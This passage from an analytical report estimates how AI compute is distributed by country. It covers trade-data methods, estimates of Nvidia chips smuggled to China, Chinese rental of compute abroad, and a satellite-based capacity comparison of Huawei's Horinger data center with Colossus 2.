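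The US share is almost the same as the hyperscalers' 71%, but only by coincidence. The hyperscalers have data centers in many countries, and other companies own chips in the United States.

In principle, the method is simple:

Compute in a country = imports − re-exports + domestic production kept at home

Domestic production matters most for China, since Huawei's chips may be both made and used there. The United States gets most of its AI chips from factories in Asia, so its imports matter.

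Customs categories make AI chip imports hard to measure. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* puts world imports of processors and controllers at $304 billion in 2023, while Epoch estimates that buyers spent $39 billion on AI chips that year. Most of the category is therefore chips for phones, computers and cars. Many AI chips also travel inside finished servers, which customs officials record under a different category.

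Re-exports can lead to double counting. Suppose Malaysia imports 100,000 chips and sends 80,000 of them on to another country. The two countries together have 100,000 chips, but they appear to have 180,000 if Malaysia doesn't record the exports. Hong Kong is among the largest importers of processors because it soon re-exports much of what it imports.

### Smuggled chips

Missing export records can also be a sign of smuggling. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 180,000 H100e at about $18,000 each, the implied price in the largest US smuggling case. Some of the servers may have been ordinary ones, and the difference doesn't include chips smuggled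 past customs in both countries.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods:

- The first adds up chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, nearly 300,000 H100e. It then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never reached China and cases nobody discovered. The result is about 530,000.
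- The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells. The result is about 700,000.

The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the second figure even though Epoch gave the first method more weight. Averaging two distributions with long upper tails pushes the median up.

The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch thinks it is probably about 25% but could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Before the other adjustments, 300,000 known H100e would mean a total of 375,000 if the share is 80% and 3 million if it is 10%.

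*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) mentions an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips. This may be Epoch's own estimate of about 466,000 chips rather than separate support for it.

Nvidia had already sold the smuggled chips to someone else, so they are in the sales total. They move from "Other" to China without increasing the world's compute. Adding them to the owners data brings China's share close to the imports estimate:

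| Chinese-owned compute, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei and Cambricon chips | 0.75 million | 3.7% |
| Nvidia chips bought legally | 0.40 million | 2.0% |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 0.66 million | 3.2% |
| Total | 1.8 million | 8.8% |

Varying only the smuggling estimate across its interval would put the total between about 7% and 13%. The agreement with the imports estimate of about 10% is encouraging, but the estimates may share assumptions about Huawei's production.

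Legal imports could also change China's share quickly. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. That is nearly as much compute as Epoch's median estimate of all smuggled compute. These chips may already count as being in China, depending on how an estimate treats Hong Kong.

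### Chips rented abroad

None of these figures include the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. US export controls generally allowed such rentals in early 2026, with limits on certain users and purposes. A server in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents from Oracle counts as American in the ownership data and Malaysian in the import data. The user data don't yet cover Chinese developers. China can therefore use a larger share of global compute than the share located in China, but no published estimate shows how much larger.

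Country estimates based on trade data also depend on the sales total. An error that affected all makers equally would leave each country's percentage unchanged, but it would carry over when the percentages were converted to H100e. For example, 10% of a world total of 20 million H100e is 2 million. If the world total were 15% too high, China's estimated compute would also be 15% too high. Misclassified imports, unrecorded re-exports and undetected smuggling add further errors, which can distort one country's estimate without affecting the world total.

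### Horinger and Colossus 2

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, China, has a capacity of 81,000 H100e. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much.

Cottier and Bye started from satellite images:

1. They measured the cooling equipment on each building, since nearly all the power that servers use turns into heat. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.
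2. They looked for signs of operation, such as water vapor above the cooling towers and blurred fan blades. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running.
3. They used Epoch's estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were available four months before each building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs.
4. They converted the chips to H100e, at 0.76 for each 910C.

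The buildings are probably not full. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies a reported rack occupancy of about 76%, which lowers the four buildings' capacity to about 216 megawatts. It estimates that the three buildings in operation use 170 megawatts.

The range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e is 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. The gap would look smaller if measured in power, because Horinger gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt, roughly half as much as OpenAI's chips did at the end of 2025.

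Horinger is unlikely to catch up with Colossus 2 soon. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, while Colossus 2 is on course for about 1.8 million by early 2027. Even if Colossus 2 then stopped growing, Horinger would have only 8% of its capacity in early 2028.

The 7% compares only two sites, so it does not measure China's share of world compute. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centers may be as large as Horinger or slightly larger, and China also has chips at many smaller sites. Uncertainty in the sales data affects the comparison too. If Huawei sold fewer 910Cs and more 910Bs in 2025, as Bernstein estimated, some of Horinger's racks may hold the slower 910B, in which case its capacity would be lower than 81,000 H100e.
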